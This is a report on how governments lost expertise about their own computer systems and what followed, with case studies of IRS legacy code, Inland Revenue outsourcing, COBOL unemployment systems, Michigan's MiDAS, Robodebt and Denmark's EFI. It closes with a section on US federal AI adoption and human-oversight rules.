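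The IRS has passed on its knowledge of its code at least once, which counts against the idea that an agency's knowledge fades as its first generation of programmers leaves. The handover probably worked because programmers had to change the code every year for new tax laws, and that work trained their successors. The agency now needs a third generation, but young programmers may hesitate to spend years learning assembly code that the IRS has been trying to abandon since before they were hired.

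The plan also lists "logic harvesting" as a task, which means working out from old code what rules it applies. Engineers would need to do some of this even with excellent documentation, because the code determines what actually happens to a taxpayer's account. But they would need to do less of it if the agency had complete manuals and could consult the experienced programmers who wrote the code.

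Meanwhile the IRS's IT department shrank by 42 percent between January 2025 and January 2026, the trade news site FedScoop reported. It lost 2,497 people to resignations and other reductions, and the agency reassigned another 1,143 to its chief operating officer's staff. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS made more than 4,000 hires across the agency in 2026, but that its total headcount had barely changed by October. These figures do not show how many of those who left could work on the master file. But if only a few people understand a program, a department can lose most of its knowledge of that program in a single round of departures.

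### Britain hands over its tax computers

Contracting out can remove system knowledge much faster, because the people who have it leave together. In the early 1990s Britain's Inland Revenue, the income tax department, had a computing office of about 2,250 people who built and ran its systems. In May 1994 it signed a ten-year contract with Electronic Data Systems (EDS), an American company. *Inland Revenue/EDS Strategic Partnership* (2000), by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, reports that about 1,900 staff moved to EDS in two groups, in July 1994 and January 1996, along with their work and most of the office's assets. A minister gave Parliament a slightly higher number, 2,074 (Hansard, 1996).

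The department had good reasons to look for outside help. Demand for computing was rising, and its home-built systems had become so complex that changes took too long and cost too much. It had trouble attracting and keeping skilled staff and was already relying on contractors. It estimated that it paid up to 30 percent more for computing than comparable organizations did. The government was also pressing departments to test their services against the private market, but an Inland Revenue manager quoted in CIO's *Yard's Measure* said that managers had wanted the change anyway and that the policy was "a lovely peg to hang it on."

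A contractor can pay more than civil service scales allow, and so keep the kind of programmers that agencies had lost to industry in the 1960s. A large supplier can also keep a rare specialist busy by moving them between customers, while a single department might need that person only a few weeks a year. Ministers expected the EDS contract to cost about £1 billion over ten years and save £225 million compared with in-house work, according to Hansard (1995). That is a saving of about 18 percent.

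By 2000 the department expected to spend about £2 billion, not counting equipment. Extra work accounted for 54 percent of the increase, inflation for 25 percent, and correcting the original contract for work and liabilities that the department had added before the handover for 21 percent, so the increase does not mean that EDS overcharged. The contract also reduced the price of the original work by about 35 percent over its life. But the expected saving cannot be verified from these figures, because nobody knows what the old computing office would have charged for the extra work.

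The National Audit Office considered the partnership successful compared with many other large computing projects. EDS had helped the department introduce major tax changes on demanding timetables. When the department compared parts of the service with the market, it found them competitive overall, although EDS's programmers had been relatively unproductive on some large projects. These comparisons covered only about 37 percent of the department's annual spending with EDS.

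### One technologist and a consultant

After the transfer, the department oversaw its computers largely by supervising the supplier, EDS. It kept or trained people to manage the contract and assess EDS's proposals. The unit for independent advice on technical strategy consisted of one civil servant and an outside consultant. The civil servant had been chief technologist of the old computing office, and the department no longer had that office to train a successor.

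The auditors also found that very few people in the department knew enough about large computer systems to advise on strategy, and that only a few understood the contract in detail. Some of the specialist units had almost no staff turnover, which gave them continuity but no new experts. The key posts had no formal succession plans. Managers knew who could cover for whom but had assumed that only one person would leave at a time.

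Ordinary project managers could also make expensive mistakes. When an experimental call center fell behind schedule, its manager did not tell the team that handled the EDS contract. The department paid for EDS staff it did not use, then paid for them again the next quarter at higher short-term rates. The people running the project did not understand how EDS charged for its work. Knowledge of tax law or programming would not have prevented the mistake, and the old in-house office would never have needed to understand a supplier's charges.

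The National Audit Office's *ASPIRE* (2006) describes how a contract with Capgemini replaced the department's contracts with EDS and Accenture in 2004. To get other companies to compete, the department contributed to firms' bidding costs, paid Capgemini's costs of taking over and paid EDS to hand over the work. It also disregarded the cost of the transition when comparing bids; counting it would have favored EDS. The auditors thought these incentives justified, and taxpayers saw no loss of service.

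*Capgemini and Fujitsu pocket "incredible" £1.2bn profits from HMRC*, a blog post by the journalist Collins (2014), reports that the staff moved again too, from EDS to Capgemini. Some of the people who understood the tax systems had therefore worked for three employers in ten years while looking after the same programs. Keeping the same people protected the service, which is an advantage over losing programmers to retirement. But the department could use their knowledge only by paying whichever company employed them.

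The 2004 contract, known as Aspire, was originally worth between £3 billion and £5 billion. By 2016 it had grown to £10 billion, and Collins (2016), in *Aspire*, called its suppliers "limbs" of the organization. Part of the growth may again reflect extra work, and the contract ran three years longer than planned. The comparison with limbs is also the judgment of a persistent critic of large government computing contracts. Still, a department that has to pay companies to compete against its current supplier is in a weak position to refuse that supplier's prices.

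In 2011, Parliament's Public Administration Select Committee published *Government and IT — "a recipe for rip-offs,"* which concluded that the government's lack of computing skills and heavy reliance on contractors were a fundamental problem. Much of its evidence came from witnesses, including smaller firms that wanted more of the work. That gave the firms a commercial reason to complain, though their complaints could still be accurate.

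*Digital Era Governance* (2006), by Dunleavy, Margetts and colleagues, had compared government computing in Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. It found that performance tended to be worse where the computer industry had more power over its government customers. Britain had both poor performance and a powerful industry. This supports the committee's concern, but seven countries are a small sample, and the comparison relied partly on the researchers' own judgments of performance and power. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a government that is bad at running computers has more reason to hire a large company to run them.

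### Unemployment claims in 2020

The most ambitious estimate of what old government systems cost comes from a study of US unemployment insurance, which each state runs on its own computers. All 50 states once used COBOL for it, and 28 still did in 2020. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) compares these states with the rest when the pandemic brought a record number of claims.

Navarrete compared credit and debit card spending in the two groups of states before and after the emergency declaration of March 13, 2020, controlling for lasting differences between states and for daily changes that affected the whole country. Spending fell 4.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states. But those states leaned Democratic and their residents were more cautious about COVID-19, so spending there might have fallen more anyway. Adjusting for each state's Republican vote in 2016 reduced the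 gap to 2.8 points, and further adjustments produced estimates between 2.4 and 2.8. Navarrete calculated that a gap of 2.8 points cost the COBOL states at least $40 billion in economic output from April to July 2020.

Benefits also arrived later in the COBOL states. The share of claims that took more than 70 days to pay rose 2.1 percentage points more there than in other states. The average state paid about 19 percent of claims that late during this period. Before the pandemic, the COBOL states had slightly fewer of these long delays, and their old systems handled ordinary claims well.

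In 2020 the states also had to change their rules, because Congress extended unemployment benefits to gig workers and the self-employed and added $600 a week to every payment. According to a congressional adviser whom Navarrete consulted, many policymakers would have preferred to replace a larger share of each person's lost wages, but reprogramming the state systems would have taken too long, so they chose the flat sum. As a result, most recipients got more in benefits than they had earned at work.

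Wisconsin's system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had been updating and extending for some 50 years. In 2020 it rejected more than 250,000 claims, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years, and the state expanded the unit that handled them by hand from 16 people to 140. Other states searched for COBOL programmers and brought some out of retirement, but there were not enough. Agencies that failed to keep this expertise can sometimes hire retirees who have it, including through the COBOL Cowboys, a group that exists to help in such emergencies.

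The spending estimate is less certain than the evidence of delays. Navarrete acknowledges that COBOL states may have had other outdated features, such as websites that did not work on phones, and the study did not measure how many people in each state understood the code. The gap is also surprisingly large. Navarrete cites an estimate by Ganong and colleagues that the entire $600 supplement raised total spending by 2.7 percent, and it is hard to see how longer delays in some states could have had an effect of similar size. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because card purchases are only about half of consumer spending and Ganong's estimate leaves out knock-on effects on other people's incomes. The official delay figures leave out the time people spent trying to file a claim.

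One result does suggest that unemployment benefits were the cause. Navarrete found no clear difference in spending among the richest quarter of households, who were the least likely to lose their jobs. If people in COBOL states had spent less only because they were more afraid of the virus, rich households should probably have cut back too. So the old systems probably did reduce spending, though perhaps by less than $40 billion.

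Navarrete also argues that replacing the systems would have been cheap by comparison. Wisconsin signed a contract worth up to $16.5 million, and at that price all 28 states could modernize for less than $500 million. This estimate assumes that Wisconsin's price is typical and that the state stays within its budget. The IRS's experience with the master file is a reason to expect higher costs, though a state unemployment system is a much smaller job.

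### The systems most in need of replacement

In 2019, GAO examined 65 federal systems and identified the ten most in need of modernization. By February 2025, agencies had replaced or modernized only three of them (GAO 2025), at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Defense Department (FedScoop 2025). Agencies expected to finish four more in the next few years and two in five years or more, and one had no completion date.

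The new audit identified 11 systems at ten agencies as the most critical. Eight of them used outdated languages, and only three agencies had modernization plans that followed recommended practice, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies 11 Most Critical Legacy Tech in Need of Modernization*. GAO looked for the worst cases, so its results do not give the failure rate for government computing in general. Agencies have typically spent about 80 percent of their technology budgets on running and maintaining existing systems. Modern systems need maintenance too, so that figure does not measure waste.

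### Money, new laws and bad management

An agency that lacks money can take decades to replace a system, even if its staff understand the old one perfectly. Bloomberg Government's *Chronic IRS Underfunding Makes Modernization Nearly Impossible* describes how the IRS, short of funds for wages and basic maintenance, diverted money meant for upgrades, including $1.3 billion for modernization. But Congress had given the agency about $4.8 billion for modernization in 2022, and later cuts to its funding did not reduce that amount. In fiscal 2024 the IRS spent about $1.5 billion on modernization, roughly a quarter less than it had planned. So a shortage of modernization money was probably not the main obstacle that year, though it may have been in others.

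New laws take up the same programmers' time. The IRS has to change the code of one of its main case-handling systems even when interest rates change. In December 2025, while the IRS was carrying out a large new tax law, an internal report warned that critical systems would not be ready when the 2026 filing season began, according to GAO. A major tax law would put pressure on any system, but it causes more trouble in one that few people understand, because each change takes longer and is more likely to break something else.

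The most direct evidence from auditors is of poor management at the IRS. The agency repeatedly changed its plans for the master file. In August 2022, six of its nine plans for replacing old systems did not explain how it would retire them. GAO later found that the agency had no team responsible for managing its reforms day to day. Lost knowledge may have contributed to some of these problems, because managers cannot reliably estimate how long it will take to replace a program that nobody fully understands. But the auditors did not test that explanation, and an agency that understands its systems can also change its plans too often.

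GAO warned in 2018 that outdated programming languages, outdated hardware and a shortage of staff with critical skills put the IRS's old systems at risk. By February 2024 the IRS had carried out all 21 of the audit's recommendations. Two years later, its investment plan still described the people who knew the old code as close to retirement. Managers can fix a budget or a project plan faster than they can train someone to understand sixty years of tax rules written in assembly language, and the people who know the code have to teach it before they leave.

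## Benefit and tax decisions made by computer, 2005 to 2025

By the late 1980s a computer decided almost every student grant application in the Netherlands, and an official looked at a case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, used the grants office to illustrate a change they saw in several large agencies. At first, officials met applicants and judged their cases. Later they worked at screens, and a program narrowed what they could decide. Eventually the program handled ordinary cases alone, and its designers had the most influence over the outcome.

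The original grants officers had a lot of freedom, and some used it badly. They might phone a student to ask how things were going, or estimate the income of a shopkeeper who kept poor accounts. They could also decide that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

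The office began to mechanize in the mid-1960s. It had to standardize the earlier steps before it could automate a later one, because the computer could print a standard decision only if somebody had already defined the possible categories. By the early 1980s, officers were still formally responsible for each decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, must be hard to avoid in a job like that. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and staff who typed in forms replaced the grants officers.

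Somebody still had to decide what a vague phrase in the law meant and write that meaning into the program. Bovens and Zouridis argued that system designers, legal staff and computer experts had acquired the discretion that grants officers used to have. For example, an administrative court rejected the designers' interpretation of the rules on students' travel costs. The mistake affected every student the rule covered, but one judgment could also correct all those cases.

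Bovens and Zouridis thought that computers had come close to perfecting the application of the law. They cited research in similar agencies that found decisions were of better legal quality when expert systems fully supported them. They expected automation to go furthest where the law has an if-then form, as when a grant depends on a parent's income. Accusations of fraud are less suited to automation because they usually depend on what the person knew or intended.

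### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). MiDAS determined whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the agency accused innocent people and fined them tens of thousands of dollars.

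Press accounts have linked these errors to layoffs at the agency around the time MiDAS started. The agency had also designed the process so that accusations could go out without anyone reviewing them. *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, a summary of the state audit by the Michigan AFL-CIO, a labor federation, says that the computer made accusations without human oversight. It adds that the notices went to online accounts that people seldom used, often after a delay of six months or more. People who never saw the notice could not correct the mistake.

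The Associated Press (2017) reported that a review that became public in December 2016 found 93 percent of the computer's fraud findings were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was then reviewing about 28,000 other findings from 2013 to 2015. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5 percent of those it had examined that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Employees had apparently played some part in many of these cases. If so, the error rate was much lower where people were involved but still close to half, so having an employee somewhere in the process was not enough.

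Claimants and their lawyers noticed the problem first. Appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Even in cases that did not involve fraud, judges sided with the agency only 21 percent of the time. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure does not measure the error rate for all decisions. Still, an agency that wins only about one in five of these appeals should investigate its decisions, even if nobody on its staff understands the program.

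In the fall of 2015, two years after MiDAS started, the agency said employees would begin double-checking the system's findings. The state auditors told the agency to explain its accusations better and communicate more clearly with the people it accused. The agency generally agreed with an earlier audit of MiDAS and said it was already making changes. But the courts were still dealing with the false accusations in March 2020, when a union newspaper, Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020), reported that up to 40,000 people had been affected.

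Lost expertise probably did not cause most of the harm. Once the agency had people examine the findings, they could tell that many were wrong, so the agency either still had staff who could judge a fraud case or could train or hire them within a few years. It had not assigned anyone to check the findings before accusations went out. Layoffs could have made this worse by leaving too few people to check them, but keeping those employees would have helped only if the agency had let them see the cases.

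The agency knew less about the system itself. Responding to another audit in 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that an aging system and dependence on the vendor affected its ability to make necessary changes, although MiDAS was only ten years old. In a press release that December, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), the agency called the technology "antiquated" and said it would replace it.

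### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the benefit offices, used tax records to claim back benefits it believed it had overpaid. Officials knew about the central flaw in the program, which became known as Robodebt, before it began. A royal commission investigated Robodebt in 2022 and 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of how the program worked.

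Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office usually had only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. If a recipient did not explain a difference between the two sets of records, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in that period and treated the result as the person's actual income.

Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. Her employer reported $26,000 for the financial year. The system would spread that evenly over 26 fortnights, giving $1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing and correctly said so. It would then count $13,000 as undeclared income and issue a demand for some of her benefits back.

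The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but it had used differences only to choose files for review. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most promising files a year. They contacted each recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer what it had actually paid. The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate, the officers would have needed about 43 years to review them.

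Most of the expected savings therefore depended on removing people from the process. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online. But only about 40 percent of recipients made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials could have predicted that the system would have to use averaging for most people. By January 2017 the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had processed.

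The online process worked so badly that the department had to bring people back. It hired staff on short-term contracts and, from 2018, used workers from labor hire companies, because the government did not want to add permanent public servants. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the department's secretary at the time described difficulties with introducing these workers. The added staff were new to the program and had no power to stop it from using averaging.

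The table lists some of the warnings the government received about averaging and what it did about each. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy.

| Date | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
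| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service told the minister that averaging produced wrong debts | Ministers defended the program |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging was not sufficient evidence of a debt | Human Services did not appeal, and continued averaging |
| July 2017 | A senior barrister, Peter Hanks, criticized the program at a conference | The department's secretary received a summary but took no action |
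| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Social Services neither had the advice finalized nor acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for the method | Human Services tried to end the court case by recalculating the debt, and asked for the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

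Front-line staff had objected too. In 2014, an assistant director in the compliance branch raised concerns that officials were proposing the idea without testing it (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A former employee told the commission that staff at one service center considered averaging illegal and unfair from the first day (Riotact, 2023). Once a program has been discredited, people may remember their doubts as clearer than they were, but the lawyers' 2014 advice was written down at the time.

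In May 2020, nearly five years after the first pilots, the government announced that it would refund or cancel the debts. This meant repaying $746 million to about 381,000 people and writing off $1.751 billion.

### Missing knowledge and ignored knowledge

An agency can fail to correct a system because nobody there understands what is wrong with it, in which case it needs to train, hire or consult someone who does. It can also fail because those in charge ignore warnings from people there who understand the problem. More training will not help in that case unless the people who understand the problem can also stop the system. Dated documents are the best way to tell which failure occurred. If they show that a warning reached someone who could have acted before the harm occurred, the people who understood the problem lacked authority, not knowledge.

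Robodebt was mainly a case of departments ignoring what their own staff knew. Their lawyers knew the law, and their compliance officers knew that people's earnings vary from one fortnight to the next. The Royal Commission found that officials had concealed the lawyers' advice, at first even from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. They later gave him the advice with a false explanation. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the program's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the program was lawful. An outside reviewer who relies on an agency for information can end up protecting the agency's errors.

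Officials faced consequences even later. In September 2024, the public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times (Wong, 2024, *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music*). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including a former secretary of the department and the minister who had authorized work on the proposal.

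The benefits agency lost some knowledge once the program was running. Luke Baker, who reviewed contested decisions there from 2014 to 2017, said that the computer's debts arrived without the explanation that the debt team used to supply, which reviewers needed. He also said that staff had no training in how to review decisions based on averaging, according to The Qldr's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*.

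The unlawful method and the pressure for savings explain more of the harm than any loss of staff. Even with all its compliance officers, the department would have made the same false claims if it had let the system raise debts from averages. Requiring proof of income for each fortnight would have led to far fewer false claims, even after the loss of many officers, though the department would have collected less money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations about both knowledge and authority. It recommended that the agency consult front-line staff on new programs and consider an internal college to train them, and that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether the law would have to change.

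### Denmark's debt collection system

The Danish case involved larger staff cuts and a system that never worked properly. In November 2005 the tax agency, SKAT, took over collecting debts owed to public bodies, which municipalities, the police and other authorities had handled. It planned a single system called EFI, from the Danish for "a shared collection system," to automate much of the work. By 2014 SKAT was collecting for about 800 outside creditors, according to *SKATs forvaltning af restancer* (2014), a report by Denmark's national auditors, Rigsrevisionen.

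The staff cuts began well before EFI, the system that was supposed to save the work, was ready. The tax employees' union DTS says the 2005 merger came with a plan to cut about a third of the staff within a few years. In June 2013, three months before the first part of EFI went into use, a minister told Parliament that the merger and other efficiencies would keep reducing staff numbers, according to Folketinget's *Faldende antal medarbejdere i SKAT følger af sammenlægningen* (2013). The US Social Security Administration had also cut staff in the 1980s before its new system was ready.

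In August 2013 SKAT moved 19.1 million claims against 600,000 debtors from its old systems into EFI. It had analyzed the old data for a year or more, mainly to find out whether they were complete and could be moved. It assumed that the claims were correct and legally enforceable. The analysis produced a list of errors to fix, but SKAT moved the data before it had fixed them all.

Some of the known errors were in the expiry dates of debts. A debt to the Danish state normally expires after three years unless the authorities take steps to collect it. If the old records gave a date that was too late, EFI would treat an expired debt as valid, and the agency might then deduct it from someone's wages. The transfer also introduced new errors. SKAT found that it had entered some claims twice and others at their original amount, although the debtor had since paid part.

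SKAT had decided that summer to introduce EFI in stages, but it had not planned how much work people would have to do by hand until the remaining functions were ready, or how many people that would take. It moved employees to the problem after the launch, but its plans set neither clear priorities nor deadlines. In September 2014 it assigned 80 percent of its collection resources to repairs until the end of the year, the equivalent of about 960 of its roughly 1,200 full-time collection positions. That left 20 percent for collecting debts. The auditors said SKAT should have made such a plan much earlier.

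The repairs failed, and on September 8, 2015, SKAT suspended automatic collection. It later abandoned EFI and went back to collecting by hand with the help of parts of the system, Rigsrevisionen (2017) reported. The suspension followed an interim report by the government's legal adviser. Days later the press published a draft review by the consulting firm Accenture, which said that EFI and a related system had fundamental, irreparable faults, according to DKNyt's *Rapport*. Headings in the final review, which Folketinget's *Overlay Report* (2015) reproduces, mention an ambitious attempt at fully automated collection and a lack of documentation and requirements.

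Unpaid debts to Danish public authorities rose from 82.7 billion kroner in 2015 to about 98.1 billion in 2016, and the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, linked the increase partly to inadequate collection. Stopping the faulty system was probably right, but staff collected less while they checked claims and worked by hand. *Danish tax commission begins interviews in major investigation* (The Local, 2019) reported that a commission of inquiry began interviewing witnesses only in March 2019, with up to 106 people on its list. The replacement system cost about 1.3 billion kroner. When its development ended, around 2021, the successor to the tax agency SKAT still needed the temporary system, according to a document from the Danish parliament.

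Lost expertise is a more plausible cause here than in Michigan or Australia, but the evidence is indirect. If SKAT had kept more of its experienced collectors, it might have realized sooner that many of the old claims were unsound. It would also have had more people to do by hand what EFI could not. But SKAT knew about many of the errors when it started the system, so some of the failure came from ignoring them. The auditors mainly criticized bad data and poor planning, and they did not establish that the lost employees would have prevented either.

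An earlier audit by Rigsrevisionen found that unpaid debts had also been rising since the 2005 merger, so EFI cannot explain the whole increase. The merger is another possible cause, because SKAT had to harmonize the rules it inherited from several authorities while reorganizing its staff. *Beretning om Skatteministeriets økonomistyring*, a report by Parliament's appointed auditors, Statsrevisorerne, describes falling budgets and stricter efficiency targets between 2011 and 2014. These could explain both the staff cuts and the premature launch.

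The agency also had an early warning about the law. In 2005 the parliamentary ombudsman asked how the planned system would comply with administrative law. He received a description almost nine years later, when part of EFI was already in use, according to Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Overholdelse af forvaltningsretlige krav i forbindelse med udviklingen af SKATs IT-system, EFI* (2014). Asking this required no technical knowledge, and an answer before design began might have changed the system.

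### The Dutch departure scheme

The Dutch tax administration lost experienced people before it had replaced their work. In 2015 the government planned to cut about 5,000 of its roughly 30,000 jobs as data analysis took over routine tasks, and to recruit about 1,500 people with newer skills. In 2016 it offered staff generous terms to leave. The offer was also open to people whose jobs were not due to disappear, and managers could not keep everyone whose knowledge they needed. More employees accepted than the government had planned for, and they accepted sooner. The government closed the scheme later that year.

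In January 2017, a committee of inquiry criticized how a small group of senior officials had made the decision without the usual financial checks. The committee mainly examined how officials had approved the scheme, so its findings provide little evidence on whether the departures led to wrong tax bills.

Of the four cases, this one shows the clearest loss of expertise but has the weakest evidence that the loss harmed the public. When an agency lets people choose whether to leave, it tends to lose those close to retirement and those who can easily find other work, and both groups are likely to include experts. But attributing a particular error to their absence would require comparing offices that lost many people with offices that lost few. The same administration wrongly demanded that thousands of families repay childcare benefits, but it began doing so before 2016, so the departures could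 not have caused the policy. They could have slowed the correction of those cases.

### Programs that kept their reviewers

Australia's earlier matching program is a useful comparison with Robodebt because the same department ran it under the same benefit law, using the same kind of tax data. The computer found differences, and people investigated the largest and most promising ones. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that it gave a fair picture. The Royal Commission thought these reviews had probably found most of the money owed for the years they covered. The US tax agency had divided the work similarly in the 1960s, when its computer scored returns and auditors examined the ones it selected.

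The older program handled far fewer cases, and nobody has published an error rate for it that we could compare with Robodebt's. Some of its debts were surely wrong, but an officer had asked for evidence before raising them, a step that Robodebt removed. The department changed several other things at the same time, including how many years back it looked, so we cannot isolate the effect of removing the officers by comparing the two programs.

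The Dutch student grants office automated much more and still worked reasonably well. It kept a few experienced officials in a department for objections and appeals, so a student who disagreed with the computer's decision could have a person reassess the case. Students could then go to court, which could overturn the designers' interpretation, as it did in the ruling on travel costs. The rules were also detailed enough to program, and Parliament had passed a law for the purpose, whereas Robodebt's designers had tried to avoid new legislation.

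By the mid-1990s students were making numerous complaints about the Dutch student grant service, and its employees disliked what had become conveyor-belt work. Bovens and Zouridis describe the service in detail but do not measure how many grants were wrong. In 2024 the Dutch government apologized because the service's successor had selected students for fraud checks in a way that indirectly discriminated against those with a migration background.

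Dutch traffic fines show how an agency can keep its reviewers but reduce what they can do. After 1990, cameras recorded speeding cars and a central office sent out most fines without anyone looking at the case. A driver could appeal to a public prosecutor, who would be the first person to examine the case. Under the old system, a prosecutor could reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law no longer allowed this. The new system was fast and treated drivers equally, but a prosecutor who knew that a fine was unfair might have no power to change it.

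### Choosing cases by their failures

Michigan, Robodebt and EFI are well known because they failed, so it is hard to learn from them what causes failure. In a hypothetical group of 100 automated programs, 60 cut their experienced staff, and 1 in 20 fails whether or not it made cuts. Five programs fail, and three of those had cut staff. Someone who studies only the failures will find that most had cut staff and may blame the cuts, although 60 percent of the successful programs also made them.

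Warnings present a similar problem. Someone in a large organization probably objects to almost any new system, and if the system works, nobody holds an inquiry that would uncover the objection. Robodebt's critics were right, and for good reasons, but we cannot learn from this case how often officials overrule warnings that turn out to be mistaken. A manager who stopped every project that an employee opposed would also stop useful ones.

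A failure can show how things went wrong if the evidence lets investigators follow events in order. In Australia, they could compare the legal advice of 2014 with the proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later and see that the proposal no longer mentioned the legal problem. This establishes that officials ignored what their lawyers knew, but not how common that is. The student grants office and the earlier Australian reviews show that extensive automation and data matching do not always fail in this way, but two examples are too few to estimate a failure rate.

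The kind of inquiry also affects which explanation we reach. The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, so it could establish who knew what and when. The evidence from Michigan comes mostly from audits and case reviews, which counted errors and examined procedures. If an employee there emailed a manager a warning about MiDAS in 2013, those reviews might have missed it, and we could wrongly conclude that nobody knew about the problem.

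## AI and staffing in government, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the US and British governments have given AI tools to many of their office staff and have also cut jobs. Most of the job losses that auditors have counted had causes other than AI, and most of the savings that ministers expect from AI are forecasts. Very few offices have measured how their work changed after they introduced AI.

### What US agencies do with AI

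US agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, 69 percent more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Better reporting explains part of the increase. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the increase was about 50 percent. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 105 percent because it starts from a lower count for 2024. The federal count excludes the Defense Department and anything deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

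Much of this AI does general office work. An official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Other uses affect the public more directly. About half of Social Security's uses, 17 in all, help it process benefits or serve claimants. The Justice Department listed 170 uses in law enforcement, and the Department of Veterans Affairs listed 166 in health care. Two tools at the federal agency for children and families search grants and job descriptions for conflicts with the president's orders against diversity programs.

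Nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were still pilots or at an earlier stage. The inventory also counts a chatbot for 10,000 people and a trial for ten people as one use each, so it is a poor measure of how much work AI does and can't be used to estimate how many jobs AI has replaced.

### Who has to check the output

The main federal rules on human oversight are in OMB memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025). They apply to "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. People must be able to intervene, and anyone the decision harms must have a way to appeal. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to report each high-impact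 use individually.

Agencies classed 445 AI uses as high-impact in 2025. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of those already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell from a blank entry whether anyone tested the system. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the minimum requirements or stop using the systems. Around that time, several agencies added detail to their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label.

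The label depends heavily on the words "principal basis." If an official approves almost every claim that a program recommends, the agency could argue that the program is not the principal basis for the decisions, because the official formally makes them. The Dutch grants officers were also formally making the decisions when they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. The Biden administration's rule had also covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that the new definition was "extremely narrow." However, of the riskier uses that she could match between the two years, 175 stayed in the stricter category and 32 dropped out, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department.

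A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor, keep control of their data and write contracts that let them test and monitor what they buy. In December 2025 OMB added contract requirements on the truthfulness and political neutrality of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These rules would have addressed several of the Inland Revenue's problems with its computer contractor, but agencies need staff who can apply them.

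### The people who supervise suppliers

Among fully deployed AI uses for which agencies reported who did the development, contractors helped build 72 percent. For uses still in development, the split between contractors and in-house teams was about even. Brookings suggests two explanations. Agencies may be getting better at building their own systems, so newer projects rely less on contractors, or they may be able to build prototypes but not run them at full scale.

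The government has been losing some of the staff who could help. 18F was a unit of the General Services Administration (GSA), founded in 2014, that built software for other agencies and advised them on hiring and managing contractors. GSA called the unit non-critical and closed it on March 1, 2025, dismissing about 90 people. GSA's inspector general had found in 2016 that 18F was losing money, but after it closed, agencies that had used it to check suppliers' proposals had to find that knowledge elsewhere.

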